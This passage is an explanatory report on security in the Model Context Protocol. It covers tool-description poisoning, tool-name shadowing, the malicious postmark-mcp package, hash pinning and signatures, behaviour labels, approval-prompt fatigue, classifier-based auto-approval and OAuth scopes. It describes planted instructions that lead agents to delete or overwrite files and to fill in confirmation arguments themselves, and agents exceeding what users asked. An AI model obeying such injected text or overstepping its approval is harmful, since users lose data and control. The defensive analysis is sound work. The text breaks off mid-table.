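Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full description and marking the parts that normally only the model sees. A host can enforce this, since ordinary code can check that the text on screen matches the text given to the model, but it cannot make users read the descriptions. A person who connects ten servers with five tools each would have 50 descriptions to review before starting. They would also have to spot misleading argument names, or exaggerated claims that even an expert could check only by reading the code. Full display is most useful to an administrator who vets servers for a whole company. For everyone else, the main drawback is the time it takes, and users who face too many screens tend to approve them without reading.

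Scanning takes less effort because it can run automatically when a client first receives a definition. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. The others worded the instruction differently or placed it outside the description. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only recommended another tool on the same server, advice that helps a model choose correctly. A host that blocked every flagged tool would therefore lose some well-documented tools and still admit more than half of the attacks.

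The companies behind the frameworks do not want this job. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, and all five were rejected. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it. Microsoft said that an attacker would already need to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet servers like any other outside service, though it agreed to explain the risk more clearly.

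LangChain has a reasonable case, because a library that silently alters descriptions can break tools in ways that are hard to trace. Microsoft's argument is weaker, because a user who trusts a server to add numbers has not agreed to let its author redirect the user's email.

Another option is to limit what a definition may contain. Kosman suggests that clients accept only known schema structures and reject unexpected fields. This would have stopped the invented field, with little disruption to legitimate servers, but not the misleading argument name. MCP already recommends that tool names use only certain characters and be no longer than 128 characters. Making this mandatory would give clients another rule to enforce in code. In one of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios, Amazon's model service rejected a tool because its name contained forbidden characters.

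Restricting the description itself would have greater drawbacks. A 500-character limit would not have caught anything the scanner missed, and many descriptions already have too little detail. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that flaws in a description's coverage of a tool's functions and in its accuracy significantly affect which tool a model selects, by 11.6% and 8.8% respectively. Of the 52 tools that Ye and colleagues examined, seven had no descriptions of their arguments and another 19 had only minimal ones.

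Short descriptions can weaken security. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a spreadsheet server offered a tool that checked formulas before writing them, but the tool's description was very brief. The agent instead chose a general writing tool with a fuller description, and so bypassed the check.

Isolation deals more directly with influence across servers. A host could give each server's tools to the model in a separate context window, so that the calculator's description would never appear next to the email tool. But people use agents largely to combine tools. To email a weather forecast to a colleague, the agent has to move text from one context to the other, and that text could carry instructions too. The host could restrict the transfer to a fixed format, such as a temperature and a date, but then someone has to define a format for each combination of tools. Ye and colleagues also point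 out that IsolateGPT, an earlier isolation system, cannot prevent harm that a malicious tool does by itself. Trail of Bits recommends a cruder form of isolation, disconnecting any server that the current task doesn't need, which is only somewhat less convenient.

One framework, Pydantic AI, already blocks some of these attacks, apparently by accident, because it does not load two tools with the same name. This stopped the 14 scenarios in which a malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. Pydantic AI's overall attack success rate was 16.6%, well below that of most other frameworks. But the same rule would also cause a clash between two legitimate servers that each offer a tool called `search`. MCP recommends avoiding such clashes by adding a prefix to each name, which keeps both tools available but also leaves both descriptions in the context window.

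The most thorough remedy is for the host to discard the server's description and write its own. TrustDesc, a system by Ye and colleagues, generates the description from the tool's source code. It first extracts the parts of the code that the tool uses, then removes comments and shortens long names that might mislead a language model. The model writes a description from the resulting code. Finally, TrustDesc runs the tool on sample tasks and deletes any claims that turn out to be false.

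TrustDesc was tested on 208 tasks using the 52 tools, which came from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones. Writing a description took about 26 seconds and cost just over one cent with the cheapest commercial model. None of the harmful or misleading wording from seven publicly known attacks appeared in the new descriptions.

An attacker can still try to influence the new description through names in the code. When Ye and colleagues simulated this over 15 rounds, the agent chose the manipulated tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. The rate did not rise steadily, but the highest figure suggests that the manipulation can still bias the agent's choice somewhat. An accurate description also does not make a harmful tool safe.

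A bigger limitation is that TrustDesc needs the source code. The researchers left out eight of the 20 servers they sampled because these were remote or required a paid account. A company that runs a remote server may not want to publish its code, and even if it publishes the code, the host cannot check whether the server runs that version. The host could instead use only tools that its own developers have described by hand, but users would then lose the ability to add any server they like, which is much of the reason for a common standard.

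## Server identity and tools that change after approval

Even if a user reads a tool's full description before approving it, the approval is only useful later if the host can tell that the server and the tool are still the same. MCP gives the host little help in checking either.

### Names mean little outside one server

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's name SHOULD be unique within its server, but nobody coordinates names between servers. To avoid clashes, MCP recommends adding a prefix, which has to identify the server. A server can state its own name, but another server may state the same one, and clients SHOULD NOT rely on that name to tell the two apart.

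A server states its own name and version, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes both as unverified. They are meant for display, logging and debugging, and implementations SHOULD NOT base security decisions on them. In the July 2026 revision, a server SHOULD attach them to every result but can leave them out. The official TypeScript SDK treats a server that omits them as anonymous and still connects to it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

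The host therefore needs its own label for each server, such as the name of the configuration entry for a local server or the web address for a remote one. If the host routes each call by that label plus the tool's name, ordinary code can keep two tools with the same name apart. Otherwise, a hostile server can register the name of a legitimate tool and receive the calls meant for it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) lists this attack as "tool-name shadowing".

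A web address is better evidence of a server's identity than a stated name, because an encrypted connection comes with a certificate for that address. But the certificate only confirms that the host reached the address it asked for, and attackers can get valid certificates for domains they own. MCP's login rules cover whether the user may use the server. Metere points out that neither the certificate nor the login rules determine whether the host should accept the server's tools.

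### What a client learns when tools change

The protocol allows a server's tool list to change over time and to vary with the caller's credentials, so that people see only the tools they are allowed to use. A reviewer who inspects a server from one account may therefore not see the same tools as a user with another account.

A server can announce a change with a notice. Apart from a subscription identifier, this is the whole message:

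```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed"}
```

The notice that a server's tool list has changed does not name the tool or indicate whether the server added, removed or reworded something. To find out, the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with a copy of the old one, which it may not have kept. Under the current revision, the notice goes only to clients that have opened a stream for it. Servers do not have to offer notices, and an operator who changes a server's tools to deceive people has good reason not to send one.

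The July 2026 revision added cache lifetimes as another way for clients to keep their tool lists current. McCaffrey (2026) proposed them in *TTL for List Results*, explaining that many clients and servers have trouble keeping long-lived streams open, and that simple servers had to support notices even if their tools hardly ever changed. Every tool list now includes a `ttlMs` field, the number of milliseconds a client may treat the list as fresh. In the specification's weather example it is 300,000, or five minutes. After that, the client SHOULD fetch the list again when it next needs it.

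A server that gives its tool list a lifetime of five minutes may still change the tools sooner. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) explicitly allows this and calls the lifetime a "freshness hint". A client may also keep using an expired list if it cannot fetch a new one. Very long lists arrive in pages that may date from different moments, so a client can end up with a mixture of old and new definitions. Developers may not use lifetimes much, since Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets clients decide whether to honour them and the official Python kit sends a lifetime of zero by default.

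McCaffrey considered the security risk minimal because clients can ignore an excessively long lifetime set by a malicious server to keep them on old data. That is reasonable for stale lists, but the risk to an approval comes from fresh ones, where a new definition can replace the one the user agreed to. A short lifetime only gets the new definition to the model sooner. Notices and lifetimes help a client stay up to date, but neither requires it to compare the versions or tell the user what changed.

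The standard therefore permits silent changes to tool definitions, but a host could store each approved definition, ask for approval again whenever one changes, and still satisfy every MUST requirement.

### Cursor: the approval stayed and the command changed

Cursor read its list of MCP servers from a file inside each project. Programmers often share project files through a repository, so anyone allowed to edit the repository could edit the list. Cursor asked for approval the first time it found a new entry. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reported that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and never checked whether the command under that name had changed.

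A user might approve a harmless command that a colleague had added. If someone later replaced the command but kept its name, Cursor ran the new one without asking, and ran it again each time the user reopened the project. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity.

Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but the researchers found that the new version asked for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. Ordinary code can enforce this rule by comparing the new entry with the approved one.

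MCP allowed Cursor to tie approvals to names but did not require it to. Cursor's fix covers only the text of the entry, which can stay the same while the program it starts changes.

### postmark-mcp: the definition stayed and the code changed

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a package called `postmark-mcp` to npm, a public library of JavaScript code, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The developer had copied a legitimate GitHub project of the same name, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email that went through the server. The security company Koi discovered this and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

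Users had approved a server that sent email, and it kept sending their email correctly. An approval dialog would have shown the intended recipient, because the server added the hidden copy after the call left the host. The developer changed only one line of the sending code, so the tool's definition probably stayed the same. If it did, a client that compared definitions would not have detected the change.

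Postmark wrote that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the harmful line. But iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports that the harmful version came only two days after the first upload, so the number of versions was poor evidence of a track record.

The server's hidden copying of emails is well established, but the number stolen is uncertain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and estimated that the server copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, a range it considered conservative. The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimate would therefore mean two to nine emails a day for every download, even though some downloads probably came from automated systems or from people who never used the server.

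The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact but released no patch, and The Stack noted that people who had installed it still needed to remove it themselves. Postmark advised them to check their email logs and change any passwords they had sent by email. Users could have avoided the update by pinning the package to an earlier version, but that would have helped only those who installed it in the first two days.

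### What registries catch

npm accepted a package named after a company's product from someone outside the company. Postmark had not published its own MCP server there, so the name was free. Registries devoted to MCP do not seem much stricter, since most of those that OX Security tried accepted its test server. OX's test shows only that a new submission could get through. It does not measure how closely registries check later versions.

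A careful review of the first upload of `postmark-mcp` would have found a working email server and no harmful code. Koi found the harmful code added later because its scanner flagged a change in behaviour at version 1.0.16. A registry that stores packages could run a similar comparison on every update before releasing it. A directory that only lists the web addresses of remote servers could not do this, because the servers' operators can replace the program without submitting anything to the directory.

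### Pinning the approved definition

The simplest remedy against changed definitions does not need the server's cooperation. A *cryptographic hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a text, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. When the user approves a tool, the client calculates the hash of its definition and stores it, which is known as *pinning*. Each time the definition arrives again, the client calculates a new hash and accepts the tool only if

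hash(received definition) = hash(approved definition).

Pinning a tool definition does not require anyone to sign it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes the method in detail as part of a larger security layer for MCP. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted as a standard. The client first puts the definition into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order do not change the hash. It then hashes the definition and stores the result under the server's address and the tool's name.

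If the hashes differ, the client can ask the user, reject the tool or accept the new definition. Sharif recommends asking at lower levels of trust and rejecting at higher ones. But the draft requires a client to support at least one of these policies, so a client could accept every change it detects without telling anyone and still conform.

Sharif's hash covers the tool's name, description, input schema and, if given, the author's web address. It does not cover annotations or the output schema, although the draft's abstract refers to the "full tool object". A server could therefore start labelling a tool as read-only without changing its hash. A new tool has no stored hash to compare with, so the client stores the first one it sees. To protect an approval properly, the client would have to treat a new tool as a change to the server and hash every field that the model or the host uses.

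The main drawback is extra prompts. Correcting a spelling mistake sets off the same alert as adding a malicious instruction. The alert is also hard to judge if the client has kept only the hash, because the old wording can't be recovered from it. If the client keeps the whole approved definition, it can show the user the old and new wording side by side. Definitions are usually short, so this takes little storage.

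### Signed and versioned definitions

Pinning protects whatever definition the client saw first, even if it came from an impostor. A digital signature can help. The author signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a 2025 proposal by Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler, combines signatures with version numbers. The tool's provider signs each version of the definition, and the client checks the signature before offering the tool. If someone has altered the definition since it was signed, the check fails and the client should refuse the tool. If the provider releases a new version, the client asks the user to approve it.

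Version numbers make honest updates easier to recognise, but a dishonest provider could sign two different definitions under the same number, and both signatures would be valid. The client would still need a stored copy or hash of the first definition to notice the difference.

Sharif's draft uses both a signature and a stored hash. The tool's author signs its definition with a key that a "passport" ties to a web address, and a Trust Authority can vouch for the passport. Any organisation can run such an authority, and each client chooses which ones to trust. The client checks the signature and the address, then compares the definition's hash with the stored one. A tool with an invalid signature fails the check, but signatures are optional below the trust level at which an authority has confirmed that the passport's holder controls the web address.

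The draft, dated 21 August 2026, has the client and server agree on security settings during the opening handshake, but Model Context Protocol had dropped that handshake in July. The negotiation would need a redesign to work with the current revision.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere's May 2026 scheme determines whether a host may use a server at all. It came out of work at Enclawed, a company whose agent needed to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers without having access to all their tools.

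The server's operator signs a short document and publishes it at a fixed address on the server. The document identifies the server and states how sensitive the data it handles may be. A hospital, for example, might rank patient records above ordinary internal files. The host keeps its own list of trusted keys and runs these checks in order before it makes any call:

1. The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
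2. The signing key is on the host's list and has not expired.
3. The host allows that key to vouch for the stated level of sensitivity.
4. The signature matches the document.
5. The level is high enough for the data the host wants to send.
6. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server is at one of them.

In Enclawed's strict edition, any failure blocks the connection. The open edition gives a warning and lets the host decide whether to continue. Both record the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

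The host also has a list of permitted tools for each server it admits. For example, an administrator might allow an agent only to search Gmail and write drafts. If the model then tries to delete every message, the host blocks the call before anything reaches the network, even if the server advertises a tool for it. The list also blocks newly added tools, which pinning does not cover.

Google does not publish the signed document, so Enclawed's Gmail connection skips the check on the server's document and relies on a file that Enclawed signed itself. The Gmail example is therefore good evidence for the list of permitted tools, but it does not show whether outside operators would sign anything.

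In the largest test, a language model produced 27,025 different names for tools that were not on the list, along with 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all. A system that requires an exact name and a signature the attacker cannot produce should do this, so the result mostly confirms that the code works as designed. A more revealing set of tests found that an earlier version accepted a genuine document from the wrong address, and Metere added the address check as a result.

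The scheme does not detect later changes to a tool's definition, so the host will still allow calls to a permitted tool that keeps its name but gets a new description. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor that would compare definitions over time, much as pinning does.

The scheme's standing with MCP's maintainers is unclear. The paper's acknowledgements refer to a companion proposal, SEP #2809, but its section on future work describes the extension as not yet submitted. Metere argues that the maintainers should adopt the extension because only they can establish one format that every host recognises. That is a good argument for a common format, but adopting the extension in this form would not make MCP any safer by default, because it would be optional and hosts that did not support it would ignore the signed document.

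### What a signature cannot prove

The remedies deal with different kinds of change, and none of them covers the one that made `postmark-mcp` harmful.

| What changes | Pinned hash | Author's signature alone | Attested admission with a tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | Detects it | Accepts it if the author signs the new text | Does not check |
| A new tool appears | Detects it only if the client treats additions as changes | Accepts it if the author signs it | Blocks it until an administrator permits it |
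| The server's code, with the same definition | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A signature on a definition proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but the tool may still do something other than what the definition describes. Sharif warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe, because a malicious operator can sign a poisoned definition.

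The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed all 16 versions. Signatures might still have exposed the impersonation, because the developer did not have Postmark's key, but only to users who insisted on Postmark's signature, and Postmark had no package of its own on npm. People also install many servers from developers they have never heard of, and they learn very little from a stranger's valid signature.

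If a server runs on the user's machine, the client can pin the program as well as the definition. The client would then detect a change like the one in version 1.0.16, although someone would still have to examine the new code before approving it. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, so the client cannot hash the program and receives only definitions and results. The host can limit the data and permissions it gives a remote server, but an email server cannot work without access to the messages and permission to send them.

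## Behaviour labels and user approval

Even when a host has identified the server, it must decide whether to run each call or ask the user first. Asking every time is tiresome, but some calls are dangerous to run without approval, so the host needs to distinguish a weather lookup from the deletion of a database. MCP lets servers label their tools for this purpose.

### Four labels with cautious defaults

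The Model Context Protocol added tool annotations in March 2025. They let a server give a tool a display title and four true-or-false labels. In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers gave an example of how a client might use each label.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a client might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
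| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The weather tool's author could mark it as read-only, which would make the second label irrelevant, and leave `openWorldHint` true because the forecast comes from an outside system.

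Even accurate labels omit information an agent may need when a call fails. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice but loses the connection before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. `idempotentHint` can indicate that a repeat is safe, but no label specifies how to check whether the first payment went through or how to reverse it.

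A label also applies to the whole tool, so a tool that runs any database query has the same label whether the query reads a table or deletes it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists labels that change between calls as an open question.

### Why a label needs a trusted author

When MCP's designers reviewed the original proposal, the protocol's co-creator, Justin Spahr-Summers, thought the information in annotations would be very useful "if it could be trusted", but wondered how a client could use annotations known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the compromise was to call every annotation a hint, add the rule against trusting annotations from untrusted servers, and let each client decide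 how much weight to give an annotation based on the information it has about the server.

A label saves the user the most trouble when it lets the client skip a confirmation, but if the server's author lied, the user needed that confirmation. The client therefore has to trust the author before it can use the label. Labels can help a client tell risky tools from harmless ones when a company runs its own servers, but not when the server comes from a stranger.

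Warnings are safer to believe than reassuring labels, because a false warning only adds an extra prompt. But a client that follows the defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous, so its behaviour changes only when a label marks a tool as safe, and relying on that label requires trust.

In the same post, the maintainers distinguish a *hint* from a *contract*. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract is an enforced promise. They argue that if a proposed label is only valuable when it is true, its author is asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool. For example, a server could label a tool as unable to send data elsewhere, but only a sandbox or a network restriction can guarantee that.

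This is a good test for new labels, including the trust and sensitivity labels proposed in SEP-1913, but `readOnlyHint` does not clearly pass it. The maintainers write that a client cannot act on this label when it comes from an untrusted server, because skipping a confirmation only makes sense if the label is true.

### How servers and clients use the labels

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from the remote servers in the official MCP registry and received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. At least one of the four labels was set on 74.0% of the tools. But one publisher, which sets all four on everything it releases, accounted for 45.0% of the tools. Among other publishers' tools, the share was 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all tools were labelled destructive.

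Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found a similar pattern in a random sample of registry servers, where 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled all of them and 122 labelled none. Developers who use labels seem to give them some thought, since Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7% of labelled servers with several tools varied the labels from tool to tool.

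Clients make little use of behaviour labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and agent frameworks handle an ordinary tool call. In 39 of them, labelling a tool as destructive made no difference. The code editor VS Code skips its approval prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the prompt for tools marked non-destructive if they are also marked as either read-only or not reaching outside systems.

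In their post, the maintainers call confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, but evidently only a handful of products use them this way. As of March 2026, they knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent they found was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on.

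### Most open-source hosts never ask

MCP recommends human approval but does not require it, and Yao and colleagues found that most of the 41 hosts and frameworks they examined leave it out by default.

| Default for an ordinary tool call | Number |
|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 |
| Decides from the tool's labels (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| A language model decides (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| No approval step | 32 |

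The 32 include all 16 frameworks and 16 of the 25 finished applications. Most frameworks allow an approval step, but developers have to add it themselves.

Servers rarely make up for this. An estimated 90% of destructive tools on registry servers have no confirmation of their own (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). Most of the others require a confirmation argument that the model can fill in by itself. In one test, an instruction planted in a list of notes told the agent to delete an extra note, without mentioning the confirmation argument. Models attempted the deletion in 169 cases, and in 127 of them they supplied the argument and succeeded.

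Server and client developers often expect each other to ask the user for approval. One server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". When Yao and colleagues paired their sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, the tool could run without human approval in 60.7% of the combinations. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. These figures give every application equal weight, so they do not measure the share of users or calls that lack protection.

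Hosts could close most of the gap by following MCP's defaults and asking users to approve every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. The unapproved share for the 25 applications would then fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases involve destructive tools that their servers labelled as safe. Yao and colleagues assumed that servers were honest, so wrong labels are a problem even without an attacker.

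The drawback is that users would see many more prompts. The researchers' automatic filter flagged some tools as risky that turned out not to be destructive. The applications currently ask users about these tools in 32.5% of combinations, and that share would rise to 82.6%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people do when they see a prompt.

### How much approval prompts catch

Many approval prompts give users little information about the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow "this action". Even a command that looks routine can run arbitrary code. A user who approves a setup script, for instance, approves whatever code it contains.

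*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports fell into both groups.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse when they have something meaningful to judge.

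Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers refused less often as they saw more prompts, as would be expected from fatigue. They may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic system. Neither point easily explains why refusals became rarer over time.

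Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. It could therefore be a mistake to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust and have the product ask less often.

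Many users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Better permission prompts can save the user's attention for the decisions that matter most. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a limited area, such as files in one project folder, rather than every future use of the tool, as it did with ordinary prompts. Participants gave lasting permission 3.5 times as often with ConLeash, but each permission was much narrower. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should require stronger warnings or a second confirmation.

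### Replacing the prompt

One alternative is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can act without asking the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Ordinary code enforces the sandbox's boundary, so the protection does not weaken when the user gets tired.

But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that tasks needing the network or the host machine break the isolation. A sandbox on the user's computer also has no control over what a remote server does after it receives a call. If the agent is allowed to contact an email server, the sandbox cannot distinguish wanted messages from unwanted ones.

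Anthropic introduced another alternative, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), in March and made it the default on most Claude Code plans in August. A second language model, called a classifier, reviews each potentially risky action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text hidden in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision.

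In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's history.

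The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers. This is good evidence that it does better than a distracted person. It may still do worse than a careful one, and Anthropic continues to recommend manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Code carries out the classifier's decision, but a model makes it, so the protection is not enforceable in the way a sandbox is.

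### When the server asks the user

The weather tool's request for a GitHub username is an example of *elicitation*, in which a server requests information from the user during a call. The server can provide a form or send the user to a web page.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), clients that support elicitation MUST make clear which server is asking, offer ways to decline or cancel, and let users check and change their answers to a form before sending them. Before opening a web page, clients MUST show its domain and get the user's consent. The June 2025 revision, as copied by Glama, only recommended the rules for forms. Elicitation is now one of the few places where the standard requires a client to give the user a choice.

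Servers must not use forms to request passwords, access keys or payment details. They must use a web page instead, so that these secrets never pass through the client or the model. A hostile server can ignore this rule, and if the client can't tell whether a field called "code" is for a postcode or a login code, the user is the only safeguard.

A server can use elicitation to ask the user to confirm a destructive action, but only if the host can relay the question. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools in their sample that asked for confirmation by default. When the host could not relay the question, 30 went ahead without confirmation, 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could supply, and 38 did not perform the action.

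Refusing is the safest choice for any one tool, but would be disruptive if every server did it. Most hosts do not show these questions, so 71.0% of the combinations of destructive tools and applications would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would come after the user had approved the call, because the server cannot see the host's own prompt. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts declare whether they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when the host does not. A host's declaration could be false, but its developer has less reason to deceive its own users than the developer of an unknown server has.

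### Why sampling is on its way out

*Sampling* lets a server request text from the host's language model. A document server could use it to summarize a file without its operator paying for a separate model account. The server supplies the prompt, and the client passes it to the model and returns the answer.

The safeguard was human review, which was only recommended. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) advises applications to let users view and edit the prompt, then check the answer before the server receives it. If the request also involves tools, users have more to review, with four separate approvals in the specification's example of comparing the weather in Paris and London. People who approve 97% of prompts are unlikely to look closely at all four.

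Sampling also weakened the separation between servers, because a server could request that the client include context from every connected server in the prompt. The client could ignore the request.

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposes dropping sampling mainly because few clients supported it, its approval steps and other requirements made it hard to build, and servers could contact a model provider directly. It adds that sampling gave attackers another way to inject prompts and steal data. According to the Model Context Protocol's registry of deprecated features, the July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, and the maintainers can remove it as early as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

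Removing sampling will stop servers from reaching the user's model this way. But a server that switches to its own model account may send the user's data to a company the user has never heard of, and the host won't be able to show the request to anyone.

### Questions only during a call

The July 2026 ban on unprompted questions to the user also covers sampling requests. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) explains that tying each request to a call gives the client some context and helps users see that the request results from something they started. Users can judge a form more easily when it appears during a weather lookup than when it appears unprompted.

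The rule's immediate benefit was small. Its proposers searched GitHub and found only one program that sent unprompted requests, a contrived example that one of them had written. The rule mainly prevents future servers from adopting the practice.

It is also unusually easy to enforce. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* replaced the old requests with a format in which the server can ask a question only in its reply to a call, so it has no way to send an unprompted one. The client returns the answer along with any state the server attached. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python kit, a server built with the kit gets an error if it tries the old method on a new connection.

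The rule does not guarantee that the user wanted the call, since a poisoned tool description may have led the agent to make it. A malicious weather server can also wait for a genuine request and then ask for information it does not need. The user will know which call led to the question, but still has to decide whether to answer it.

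## Whose authority a tool call carries

A server decides whether to carry out a tool call based on the credential sent with it, because the server has no access to the host's approval dialog or the conversation that led to the call.

### What each party can check

A tool call can pass from the user to the host, then to the server, and then to an outside service such as a mail provider. Each has less information about what the user wants than the one before it.

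| Link | What the receiver can check | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| User to host | The user's words and the call the model proposes | Which text in the context window led the model to propose it |
| Host to server | Whether the access token is valid, whose account it is for and what it permits | Whether the user asked for this action |
| Server to outside service | Whether the server's own credential is valid | Which conversation the request came from |

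Keeping the conversation private from servers therefore leaves even an honest server without evidence of what the user asked for.

Suppose a company's file server recognises two permissions, `files:read` and `files:write`, names that Model Context Protocol uses in its own examples. On Monday a user asks an agent to summarise some contracts and agrees to let it read files. The user then wants to save the summary. The server refuses, because the token only covers reading, and replies that this operation needs `files:write`. The client asks the user for more access and receives a new token, which might contain these fields among others:

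```json
{"sub": "user-417",
 "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
 "scope": "files:read files:write"}
```

The token's fields identify the user's account, the server that should accept it, and the permitted kinds of action. On Tuesday, while the token is still valid, the user asks for a summary of a new contract from a supplier. Someone has planted an instruction in the contract, and the model responds by overwriting a different contract. The server receives a valid token for the right account with permission to write. Nothing in the credential distinguishes this call from Monday's harmless one.

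A read-only token would have stopped the overwrite. But when a client needs another permission, MCP's procedure is to request

permissions already requested ∪ permissions the server now requires.

The practical reason for this is that the server's reply may list only the permissions the current operation needs, and a token limited to those would cut the client off from its other work. As a result, a client's access grows as it takes on new tasks, and this procedure never reduces it. Clients SHOULD start with as little access as possible, but if the server does not indicate which permissions a request needs, they fall back on requesting the full list it publishes. The maintainers intend that list to cover only basic functions, but each server's developer decides what to put on it.

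### How MCP adopted OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program sends the user's browser to an *authorization server*, where the user logs in and agrees to permissions called *scopes*. The browser returns with a short code. The program exchanges the code for an *access token*, which it attaches to every request. In MCP, the client is the program and the MCP server is the service that accepts the token. A thief can also make requests with a stolen token, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that these requests "appear legitimate" to the server.

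MCP had no authorization rules at launch in November 2024, so developers had to design their own logins. Later revisions added protection against specific attacks.

| Revision | Main addition | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
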